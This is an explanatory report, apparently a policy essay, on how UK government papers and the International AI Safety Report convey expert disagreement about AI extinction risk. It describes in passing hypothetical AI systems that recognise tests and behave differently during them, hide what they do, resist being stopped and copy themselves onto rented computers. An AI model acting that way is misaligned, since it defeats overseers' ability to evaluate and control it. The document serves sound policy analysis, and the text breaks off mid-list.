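# Presenting expert disagreement about AI risk to governments without a consensus figure

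## Why there is no agreed figure for AI risk, and what officials can be given instead

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Some put the chance far below 1%, others above 50%, and no scientific body has produced a figure that governments accept. Researchers call this danger existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, though definitions vary between studies. Officials still have to brief ministers, who decide whether to regulate AI companies, pay for safety research or seek agreements with other states. Officials can describe the disagreement instead of giving a single figure, but different descriptions of the same estimates can leave very different impressions.

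At the end of November 2026 Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs of warnings that AI could advance beyond human control, and within days the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested that he was worried about human extinction, as Lynch reported in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (2026). An official preparing Narayan's next briefing would find that experts disagree widely about that risk. Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the government's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at the AI company Anthropic, puts the risk above 10% within ten years, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award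 for work that underpins today's AI, is not worried "at all", as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). If that means he puts the risk below 0.5%, his estimate and Irving's differ by a factor of at least 100. A minister could not dismiss either man for lack of credentials.

Ordinary researchers are just as divided. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

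Published figures differ partly because people are answering different questions. Hinger's figure covers ten years, while the survey question had no end date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used another definition, a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The middle answer among its experts was 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so a figure means little unless officials know which rate of progress the expert assumed. Second-hand figures for named people are even less reliable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses informal shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, lists Geoffrey Hinton, one of LeCun's fellow prizewinners, at about 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at 10–20%, and warns that many experts give no time frame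 and that "doom" can mean several different outcomes. These differences cannot explain the spread of answers in the survey, where more than a thousand researchers read the same question (perhaps not all in the same way) and still gave answers across most of the scale.

### What a probability means when nothing has happened yet

Governments estimate many risks by counting past events. An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down next year by dividing last year's fires by the number of houses, and two insurers with the same records will get much the same answer.

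Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past cases, because there have been none. A few years without one rule out very little. Even if the chance had been one in two every year, four years would pass without a catastrophe one time in sixteen. Past years are also a poor sample of future ones, because the worry is about systems more capable than those of the past.

A probability for an event without precedent expresses a degree of belief. An expert who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe means that it would be about as surprising as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Such beliefs can rest on good or bad reasons. An outsider can check a forecaster's probabilities over many questions, such as those about elections or economic statistics, because about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. Forecasts of extinction cannot be checked this way, because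 it can happen only once and nobody would be left to score them. The nearest substitute is a forecaster's record on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found no overall difference in accuracy between specialists and expert generalist forecasters on such questions, so the record gives officials little reason to prefer either group's long-range figures.

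In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), the UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool". It noted that surveys of AI experts use different questions and definitions, and can suffer from small samples and selection bias. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that no "objective" probability is available but argues that subjective estimates still belong in policy decisions. These positions are compatible because an estimate from someone who has studied the subject is some evidence, though much weaker than a fire insurer's actuarial table.

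The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

Uncertainty is how unsure one expert is, as shown by their own probability or range, while disagreement is how far apart different experts' answers are. If a briefing gives one averaged figure, officials cannot tell the two apart.

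Two imaginary panels of ten experts are asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe. On the united panel, all ten say 10%. On the split panel, nine say 0.1% and one says 99%. The mean is 10% for the united panel and 9.99% for the split one, so an official who reports only the mean would give the minister almost the same figure in both cases.

Yet the panels are otherwise very different. The members of the united panel agree with each other, and all of them are unsure what will happen. Each expert on the split panel is close to certain, and because they disagree, at least one of them is badly wrong.

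If the minister trusts all ten experts equally and has to decide tonight, the shared mean may be good enough. If there are a few months to spare, the next step depends on the panel. The united panel's members already agree on the figure, so they have little to gain from arguing about it. The minister would do better to pay for new evidence about AI systems while taking precautions suited to a one-in-ten risk. With the split panel, the obvious first step is to find out what the lone expert believes that the other nine do not. Forecasters call this kind of question a crux, meaning that its answer would move people on one side towards the other. Settling it could take the figure close to zero or close to 100%.

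The split panel's mean also depends heavily on who is included. It drops to 0.1% without the lone expert who says 99%, and rises to about 18% if a second person who says 99% joins. The united panel's mean stays at 10% if any one member is absent.

The median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order, does differ between the two panels. It is 10% for the united panel and 0.1% for the split one. But it doesn't reflect the dissenter's view, since the lone expert could move from 99% to 1% without changing it. The 2023 survey shows a milder version of this pattern, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Both figures are correct summaries, but an official who picks one decides how much notice the minister takes of that minority.

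Experts' estimates of AI risk reflect both uncertainty and disagreement. Irving's 50% is largely uncertainty. He says that he is "not claiming precision" and that the figure reflects unresolved fundamental debates. LeCun, on the published evidence, has almost no uncertainty about extinction. The gap between their estimates reflects disagreement, and averaging them to 25% would represent a view that neither man holds.

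### Whose answers count

Most of the numbers come from domain experts, who work on AI or catastrophic risk, and superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accuracy on earlier, mostly short-range questions. A tournament brought the two groups together in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* credited both with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". The tournament was meant to produce consensus estimates, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts, but the groups did not converge, and their estimates of AI risk remained roughly tenfold apart.

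People labelled "domain experts" differ in their knowledge, commercial interests and access to AI systems. Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. The Government Office for Science observed in Annex A that many of the experts who expect artificial general intelligence soon (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) have a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally cannot inspect the systems.

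Answers differ again outside the profession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered almost the same question as in the 2023 survey. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the wording differed slightly, so the comparison is no guide to public opinion. It does show why the phrase "people who follow AI closely think" is useless in a briefing unless the official says which people.

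### Four ways to report the answers

An official with a set of expert answers can give the minister a single summary figure, such as the mean or the median. The official can give more detail by showing the distribution of answers, usually in a chart of how many experts gave each value. A third option is to describe named camps, groups of experts who share a conclusion and most of the reasons for it. Governments have mostly used a fourth option, saying that "some", "many" or "most" experts hold a view without giving a count. An official using each option would describe the two imaginary panels as follows.

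| Format | Ten experts at 10% | Nine experts at 0.1%, one at 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single figure: mean | 10% | 10% |
| Single figure: median | 10% | 0.1% |
| Distribution of answers | Ten answers in one column | Nine answers near zero, one near 100%, none between |
| Named camps | One camp, or several if the reasons differ | Two camps, with the reasons of each |
| Words | "Experts agree that the risk is low but real" | "Many experts think this very unlikely, though some disagree" |

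A single figure is the easiest to remember, to compare with other risks, and to obtain, since any official can now ask a chatbot for one. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models probably echo published expert polls and other human writing, and warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist among people. An official who asked five chatbots could conclude that the matter was nearly settled.

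The distribution shows that an expert dissents but not why, whereas sorting experts into camps shows their reasons. *The Economics of p(doom)*, for instance, contrasts experts who see AI as a controllable tool, and give low estimates, with experts who see it as an uncontrollable agent, and give high ones. But some experts fit neither camp. According to The News International, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject both the fatalism they see among AI safety researchers and the dismissiveness they see among cybersecurity specialists. A two-camp briefing would have to omit or misplace them. Experts who give the same estimate can also belong to different camps, which a minister would want to know before choosing a policy. Ten experts might all say 10%, five because they fear terrorists with AI tools and five because they fear loss of control, where AI systems operate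 outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

Describing expert opinion in words commits the official to the least. "Many" can mean 90% of experts or 40%, so the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* could place "many experts" on both sides of the argument about loss of control.

The choice of format would matter less if governments had said how much risk they will tolerate. If a minister had decided to act on any risk above 1%, for example, an official could report that nine of the ten experts on the split panel put the risk below that threshold and one put it far above, and the exact figures would hardly matter. Britain has no such threshold. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps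 in the country's arrangements for AI safety, and says that decisions about which risks to accept must rest with the government. Until ministers set a threshold, officials cannot know which part of the distribution they can safely leave out.

### The main documents

A government-facing assessment is a report to ministers and officials on what researchers know about a risk, and it does not set policy. The main assessments of advanced AI appeared within a little over two years.

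- 25 October 2023: the UK government published the discussion paper together with Annex A, to which more than 50 experts had contributed. Both concern "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. The government wrote the discussion paper to inform the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park the following month, and stated on the publication page, *Frontier AI* (2023), that it does not represent government policy.
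- May 2024: an international team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the third of the 2018 Turing Award winners, released an interim version of what became the *International AI Safety Report*. Its mandate came from the governments that met at Bletchley Park, and it appeared in time for the next summit, in Seoul.
- January 2025: the team published the first full report, shortly before the Paris summit.
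- February 2026: the second full report followed, with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no specific policy recommendations. To give policymakers a better sense of the range of possible outcomes, Bengio and colleagues added scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

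## How the UK's 2023 frontier AI papers put disagreement into words

The two UK papers published before the Bletchley Park summit present expert disagreement differently. In the discussion paper, the UK government described experts as divided over loss of control. In Annex A, the Government Office for Science wrote that many experts thought an existential threat highly unlikely, but it used no comparable phrase for the experts who were worried. Neither paper gives the number of experts on either side. They use words such as "some" and "many", and only the footnotes show the evidence for them.

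### "Many experts" on both sides

In the discussion paper's chapter on loss of control, the government wrote that the likelihood "remains controversial" and that many experts thought it very low. In the next sentence it wrote that "many experts" were concerned that losing control was "a real possibility" and could be permanent and catastrophic. Repeating "many" suggests an even split, but in a field of several thousand researchers, both sentences could be true if opinion were split 90–10.

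The wording also changes from page to page. The same chapter opens with "some experts" who fear that AI systems will seek influence at humans' expense, and a few lines later "many experts" are worried about losing control. The sceptics are "many" in that chapter but "some" in the introduction and the conclusion. The first change may have a reason, since the opening sentence concerns AI systems that actively seek power, whereas the later one also covers people gradually handing over decisions, which more experts might find believable. A reader cannot tell whether the drafters had that difference in mind.

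Annex A is less balanced. Its executive summary states that there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, but that "many experts see this as highly unlikely." The main text repeats that "many experts" think the likelihood very low, then cites "others" who are also critics. They object that nobody can independently test hypothetical scenarios and that attention may drift from more immediate harms. Worried experts appear only indirectly, in a remark that the debate has led to calls for governments to treat the risk as a global priority. Yet the Government Office thanked Geoffrey Hinton as a contributor, and the discussion paper names him among the scientists who had raised concerns about catastrophic harm.

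The two papers concern different outcomes, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Annex A defines existential risk as human extinction or societal collapse. An expert could think that losing control of AI is a real possibility and that extinction is highly unlikely. But few ministers would notice this difference, and one in a hurry would probably remember only which side was described as "many".

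### What the footnotes contain

The discussion paper supports its sentence about sceptics with one reference, in footnote 248, to an opinion article by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna called "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". The article is reasonable evidence for the second half of the sentence, that some people think talk of future risk distracts from present harms. But it has only two authors, so it cannot show that many experts think loss of control very unlikely. The government cited the article again in footnote 271, this time for researchers who doubt that anyone can assess such scenarios.

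The Government Office drew on the same article in Annex A, but the reference list at that point runs one number behind the text. Readers who look up note 114 instead find an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which covers the dangers that Bender and Hanna consider hype. The statement that many experts think existential risk very unlikely has no footnote. The Government Office may have based it on conversations with its more than 50 contributors, which would be better evidence than a magazine article, but it published no tally of their views.

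Footnote 249, on the worried experts, is much more detailed. It names Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and describes a 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories included the chief executives of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and more than 100 AI professors, which is "many" by most standards. But the statement is about priorities and gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it. It also does not mention loss of control, and the list of signatures does not show how many people read the statement and declined to sign.

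So the worried side has over 100 people behind its "many" and the sceptical side has two. This doesn't show that the sceptics were fewer, because people who think a danger is remote have little reason to organise a statement about it. A drafter who searches for documents will therefore find more from the worried side, whatever the true split. The government had a survey, which is the only way to correct for this.

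### The survey behind "many, if not most"

The survey appears in an earlier chapter of the discussion paper, on when AI might match human performance. After describing the companies and surveys that suggest this could happen fairly soon, the government wrote that "many, if not most, other researchers" do not expect it within twenty years and "do not agree that it is a concern". Footnote 102 cites a magazine article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not as close as people might think, and a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran the survey in May and June 2022 and reported it in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022).

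Michael and colleagues gave respondents a series of statements and four possible answers, from "agree" to "disagree", with no neutral option. Their percentages combine full and weak agreement, and leave out people who did not take a side. Four statements concerned AGI and major risks:

- 58% agreed that understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, "should be a significant priority for NLP researchers".
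- 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI.
- 73% agreed that automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
- 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

None of the survey's questions were about when AI would match human performance, so the survey does not support the government's claim about the next twenty years. The only source that supports it is Marcus's article.

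The statement closest to the claim about concern is the one on AGI as a priority. If 58% agreed with it, 42% did not, which would justify "many" but not "most". But the match is loose. The statement covers benefits as well as risks, so a researcher who was simply excited about AGI would have agreed. If "concern" means fear of catastrophe, the statement about nuclear war is a better comparison, and "most" would be correct because 64% rejected it. The drafters may have been thinking of that figure, but the footnote does not identify a question. The word "other" makes the claim even harder to check, because it excludes researchers who expect human-level AI soon, and nobody knows how many that leaves.

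The 36% figure probably understates serious concern, because some respondents told Michael and colleagues that the comparison with all-out nuclear war was far too strong and that they would have agreed with something milder. Others objected to the idea that AI makes "decisions" at all, because people choose how to build and use it. "Plausible" is also vague, since one researcher might use it for a 1% chance and another only for 20% or more.

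The results cover 327 people, about 5% of the 6,323 who had published enough in the field's main venues to qualify. A random sample of that size would give the 58% result a margin of error of five or six percentage points. But the respondents were volunteers, and 37% of them had heard about the survey on Twitter. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association. The real error could be a good deal larger, though nobody can calculate it.

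All these details would have fitted in a footnote. Two notes earlier, in footnote 100, the government had listed three surveys that suggested human-level AI might come relatively early, and gave the number of respondents (406, 296 and 734), response rates of 17% to 20% and a warning about possible bias. It didn't give readers the same information to judge the evidence for the sceptical view.

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how others in their field would answer. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree that existing techniques, given enough computing power and data, could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Their guesses about AGI were much closer. Specialists can evidently misjudge opinion in their own field by 30 points, so a civil servant who uses a phrase like "many experts" after a few months of meetings is unlikely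 to be more accurate.

### What Annex A did better

The Government Office for Science was far more informative about disagreement over when AGI might arrive. In Annex A it reported that the experts it had consulted gave dates ranging "from 2025 to 2070 to never", and noted that they were not a representative sample. It also reported that in surveys between 2011 and 2022, the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2068. It gave some idea of who held which view, reporting that several people at the leading AI companies thought some form of AGI possible within five to ten years, while other experts did not think it possible at all.

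A minister could learn a lot from those few sentences, including that experts disagreed too widely for any single date to be useful. The passage omits how many experts held each view, so "never" might be the view of one person or twenty. Still, the Government Office consulted the same people for the same paper, so it is hard to see why it could not have written something similar about existential risk.

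It also explained one reason for the disagreement over dates. Some contributors thought that more computing power, data and money would continue to produce breakthroughs with existing designs. Others thought this approach would reach its limits, and that further progress would then depend on new designs and better hardware. The Government Office noted that some experts held views between these two, and listed developments that could stall the current approach, such as a shortage of high-quality training data or computing power. An official could watch for those developments and adjust the advice to ministers as they occurred. Later researchers have used surveys to group experts by their views more systematically.

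In its warning about commercial interests, the Government Office explained that AI companies compete for investment, which depends partly on how powerful people think their models are, and for users, whose data help to improve the models. It judged these incentives "highly likely" to influence what people in the industry said, in private as well as in public. This warning applied directly to its own evidence, since its contributors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

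The Government Office called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" and gave specific objections. Forecasts rest on assumptions about the future and can leave out important factors, such as new regulation, public acceptance or what people might achieve by combining several AI systems. Forecasters may come from too narrow a pool, and they often overestimate or underestimate technological progress. It thought such forecasts were stronger when combined with qualitative judgement. These criticisms are fair, but most of them apply equally to "many experts see this as highly unlikely". That statement also depends on which experts were consulted and what they assumed, and the lack of a number makes these weaknesses harder to see.

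Annex A presents five scenarios for 2030 instead of forecasts. The Government Office built them with more than 30 experts by combining five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how people use it, and how well countries cooperate. In "AI disappoints", developers struggle to improve on existing systems and investors move on. In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a company launches a product that it calls AGI, and evaluators cannot tell whether it recognises tests and behaves differently during them. The other three concern the sudden spread of powerful open-source AI agents, job losses that cause a public backlash, and widespread AI-assisted crime.

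Scenarios let officials prepare without first deciding which experts are right. For example, officials can check whether a proposed law would help in all five futures or only in one. But the Government Office gave no probabilities, so a reader may assume that the five are about equally likely. It also left out any largely benign future, because it wanted to test policies against difficulties. The scenarios therefore cannot replace a summary of expert opinion, since none of them matches the view of experts who expect powerful AI to turn out well.

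### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts avoid vague language about likelihood by using a standard probability yardstick, a table that matches certain expressions to ranges of probability. The government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment publishes the yardstick, and the Government Office reproduced it in Annex A of the paper. The right-hand column below shows where the paper uses the same expressions.

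| Term | Range | Use in Annex A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote chance | 0–5% | – |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | AI poses an existential threat, in the view of "many experts" |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | The debate on existential risk ends soon |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | – |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | A few more large companies enter the market within 18 months |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Industry keeps its advantage over universities in access to computing power |
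| Almost certain | 95–100% | The most capable models improve over the next few years, if developers have the resources |

Most of these judgements are the Government Office's own and concern the near future, and an official can give each a rough number. The exception is existential risk, for which it gave no rating of its own beyond saying that it could not rule the threat out. It attributed "highly unlikely" to other people.

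On the yardstick, "highly unlikely" means a 10–20% chance. Ministers who applied that range to the sentence meant to convey scepticism would conclude that many experts see a 10–20% chance of human extinction or societal collapse. That is higher than the median of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which would be a "remote chance" on the yardstick. The Government Office almost certainly did not mean this. The main text has "very low likelihood", which is not a yardstick term, and whoever wrote the summary probably chose "highly unlikely" as ordinary English. But the paper does not explain which sentences the yardstick covers, and the readers most likely to apply it are officials who use it at work. The discussion paper's "real possibility" of losing control could be misread in the same way, because it is very close to "realistic possibility", which means 40–50% on the yardstick. Experiments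 have tested whether readers keep to such ranges.

Careful use of the yardstick would have solved only part of the problem, because it is too coarse at the low end. "Remote chance" covers everything from zero to 5%, so two experts who put the risk of extinction at 5% and 0.005% would get the same label, although their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. That difference hardly matters for most intelligence questions, but a minister might spend heavily to prevent a 5% risk of extinction and nothing to prevent a 0.005% risk.

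The yardstick also cannot show disagreement, because it puts one assessor's uncertainty into words. On the split panel of ten experts described earlier, nine would say "remote chance" and one "almost certain", and no single term would fairly represent their views. Officials would need to report each group's term and how many experts chose it.

### A committee that did rate the risk

Three months after the summit, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee used likelihood terms to give its own judgement of existential risk. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), it concluded that there was a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of existential risks materialising. It thought it almost certain that they would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within a decade.

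This statement is better than Annex A's in two ways. The committee took responsibility for the judgement, so readers know whom to question, and it set deadlines, the first in February 2027. An official comparing AI with other threats could make some use of it.

However, these estimates are inconsistent if they are read using the yardstick. "Highly likely" not to happen within a decade means a probability of 80–90%, which leaves a 10–20% chance that it will. Yet the overall risk, with no deadline, is a "remote chance" of at most 5%, and a risk cannot be larger over ten years than over all time. The committee did not mention the yardstick in this passage and may have been using everyday English, but all three of its expressions are yardstick terms, and an official could easily read them that way.

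The evidence behind the rating was also thin. In the paragraphs leading up to it, the House of Lords committee cited a handful of witnesses and submissions:

- Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models".
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought such models only "a piece of the puzzle", but could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to supply the missing abilities.
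- Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute wrote that current capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those that an existential risk would require.
- A Microsoft policy director expected AI safety to mature further.

None of these remarks contains a probability of catastrophe, and the chair had not asked for one. According to the transcript published by UK Parliament, she asked Blunsom to describe the debate between limited and existential risk, and where large language models belonged in it. His answer was about one type of AI, and he helps run a company that sells it.

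The only numerical probability in the passage came from the government's discussion paper, but the committee misdescribed it. The discussion paper said that in some surveys of published machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a greater than 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. The committee attributed a 10% chance to "some surveys of industry respondents" instead. It added that "others" think such developments unlikely and not a concern, a view that in the discussion paper rests on the 2022 survey and Marcus's article. The committee's readers could not tell from this that a majority in that survey had called AGI a significant priority. The 10% figure could not have produced the committee's rating in any case, because it is a forecast of human-level AI rather than extinction.

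In its report, the House of Lords committee complained of "little consistency in terms or methods" in writing on AI risk, and a footnote lists the discussion paper and its annexes among the examples. The committee asked the government to publish an agreed classification of AI risks and a risk register. Parliament's own web feature on the inquiry, *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (2024), still opens with the usual formula, in which "some say" the changes are over-hyped and "others worry" about machines beyond human control.

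### Official wording in 2026

By January 2026 officials had more research to draw on, but they were still not counting experts. That month the House of Lords Library, which prepares impartial briefings for peers, wrote a briefing for a debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. It said that "some experts" argue that future AI systems could evade human control, and that "some experts" argue that this could present an existential risk. The Library cited Annex A and the first full International AI Safety Report for the existential claim, but did not repeat Annex A's statement that many experts think the risk is highly unlikely.

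The briefing also quotes Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who told Parliament in December 2025 that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". In 2023 the government had written of "many experts" on both sides of this question, but Narayan's statement doesn't mention the sceptics. Opinion may have shifted in two years, or ministers may have become more worried, but the wording doesn't show which.

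The House of Lords Library was clearer than the 2023 papers in one respect, because a peer could tell from it what experts disagreed about. It separated the present, where experts agree that AI systems cannot undermine human control, from the future, where they disagree about "when, if ever" this will become a significant risk. But for the debate on superintelligent AI, meaning AI that could outperform people at all cognitive tasks, the Library's footnote cites two press articles, one calling for a ban and one calling the fears overdone. Footnotes 248 and 249 use published opinions to represent each side in much the same way.

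### Rewriting one sentence

The UK government could have written a more informative sentence in 2023 without any new research, because the survey in footnote 102 offers rough counts for both sides of the argument about catastrophe. Its original wording was that the likelihood of losing control "remains controversial, with many experts thinking the likelihood is very low". A version that states who, how many and on what evidence might read:

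In a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing, 64% of those who took a side disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. The 327 people who replied were about 5% of those eligible.

A minister would learn from the new sentence that the sceptics were a majority in this group and that the worried minority was more than a third. The word "many" conveys neither fact. The new sentence is long, and it covers only one research field and one kind of catastrophe. The original seemed to cover more but had no evidence for doing so, and readers can now see the limits. Where nobody has surveyed experts, officials can still name people. "Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 AI professors have called for action on extinction risk" is more useful than "many experts are concerned".

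An official writing today should start with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which received about four times as many responses and asked for a probability.

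## How the International AI Safety Report is drafted and where disagreement appears in it

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the same summit as the two UK papers, but its writers work under a written rule about disagreement. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets the rules for the first two publications, tells them to "acknowledge where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". The 2023 papers seldom explained why experts disagreed about catastrophe. The Report has done so more often, although an explanation in a chapter may be missing from the summary that ministers are most likely to read.

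### From first draft to publication

The February 2026 edition went through five stages, going by the account that Bengio and colleagues give in it:

1. A team of more than 30 people, under the Chair (Yoshua Bengio), two lead writers and three chapter leads, wrote the first drafts.
2. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts on their own subjects.
3. The team sent a combined draft to an Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations.
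4. The writers and the Chair considered the comments and made the changes they thought appropriate.
5. The Chair took ultimate responsibility for the result.

Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member to the panel. Members gave only technical feedback, and taking part did not commit them to any policy. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had a nominee on the panel for the first two publications but not for this one.

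None of these groups voted on the text. Bengio and colleagues warn that it does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. An official would therefore be wrong to tell a minister that "over 100 experts agree" with a passage. More than 100 experts helped summarize the research, but some of them may disagree with parts of the summary.

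The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They know the systems better than almost anyone else, but they have the commercial interests that the Government Office for Science warned about in Annex A. The 2026 edition lists the reviewers without recording what they asked the writers to change.

### What happens to a reviewer who disagrees

Under the 2024 rules, the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring the panel to consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and those who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government gave this right only to panel members, who are nominated by governments and international organisations, and not to senior advisers, writers or company reviewers.

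The option of recording dissent seems to have remained open. The UK government (2025) stated that the first full report followed these rules. Its web notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), updated in July 2025 while the second report was in preparation, still mentions that dissenting views can appear in the text. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), has a one-page section headed "Differing views" just before the glossary, but the tables of contents of the two later editions list nothing similar. A dissent could still be in a footnote, but few ministers would find it there. Perhaps the later panels agreed more, or members who disagreed preferred to settle the wording in private.

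The contributors have also changed how they describe their disagreements. In the interim edition they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and they kept that sentence in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). In the 2026 edition they wrote only that they "differ on some points", and in the same sentence they turned to what they have in common.

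The list of contributors is little evidence that they reached agreement. Geoffrey Hinton, who is worried about catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, who dislikes both fatalism and dismissiveness, were senior advisers to both full reports. Sayash Kapoor, who shares Narayanan's view, belonged to both writing groups. No passage on loss of control attributes a view to any of the three as a contributor, so readers have to look elsewhere for their positions.

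A critic could object that the Chair, Bengio, is not neutral, because the UK's 2023 discussion paper named him alongside Hinton as a scientist worried about AI, and the rules give him the final say on wording. The safeguards are the duty to present debates objectively, the number of reviewers, and a panel whose members come from countries with very different interests. These don't remove his influence, but the wording on loss of control has, if anything, moved away from the most worried experts since he took over.

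The choice of subjects is open to a similar objection. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as separate topics. Critics such as Emily Bender and Alex Hanna would have more grounds to object than before. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to complement broader assessments, including one by the United Nations. They also warn that including a risk in their chapter on risks does not imply that it is likely, severe or in need of a policy response.

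### Loss of control in three editions

In the summary of the May 2024 edition, Bengio listed loss of control together with large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and described the likelihood of all these scenarios as "debated among researchers". A minister could not tell from this whether researchers were more divided about some scenarios than others.

The next sentence is more useful because it gives three sources of disagreement. Experts have different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well those measures will work and how quickly AI will advance. The first two concern people's response to AI rather than AI itself. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 1% because she expects strict regulation. A minister who hears only the 1% may decide that regulation is unnecessary, which would remove the reason the figure was low.

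The January 2025 edition has the most informative description of the spread of views. Bengio reported a broad consensus that existing AI systems could not cause a loss of control, but opinion varied greatly about the next several years. Some experts considered loss of control in that period "implausible", some considered it "likely to occur", and others saw a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because it could be so severe.

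That third group is easy to overlook in a debate between alarmed and unworried experts. Its members may support precautions without expecting a disaster, much as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The sentence also includes a rough time frame, but "some" is as vague here as in the UK papers, and a "modest" likelihood could mean 2% or 20%.

The February 2026 edition divides experts into two groups instead of three. Bengio and colleagues again report that some experts find loss of control implausible. The others think it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because of its potential severity. The edition no longer has a separate group for experts who think loss of control is likely, and it no longer gives a time frame. Geoffrey Irving, who estimates the risk at about 50%, would now be in the same group as someone who estimates it at 2%. The new description is accurate, because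 both think the risk merits attention, but it leaves out how worried the most worried experts are.

Bengio and colleagues do not explain the change. One reason could be their definition, which covers only cases where AI systems actively undermine human control. They discuss people gradually handing over decisions to AI under a separate heading, human autonomy. An expert who thinks this gradual handover is likely but an AI rebellion is far-fetched would therefore count as a sceptic, even though a broader definition would class them as worried.

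The 2026 chapter does give better reasons. According to Bengio and colleagues, experts disagree about three things, all of which would have to go wrong for AI to escape control:

- **Capabilities.** AI systems would need to be able to hide what they are doing, carry out long plans and resist attempts to stop them. Today's agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) lose track of long tasks, and cannot reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers on which to copy themselves.
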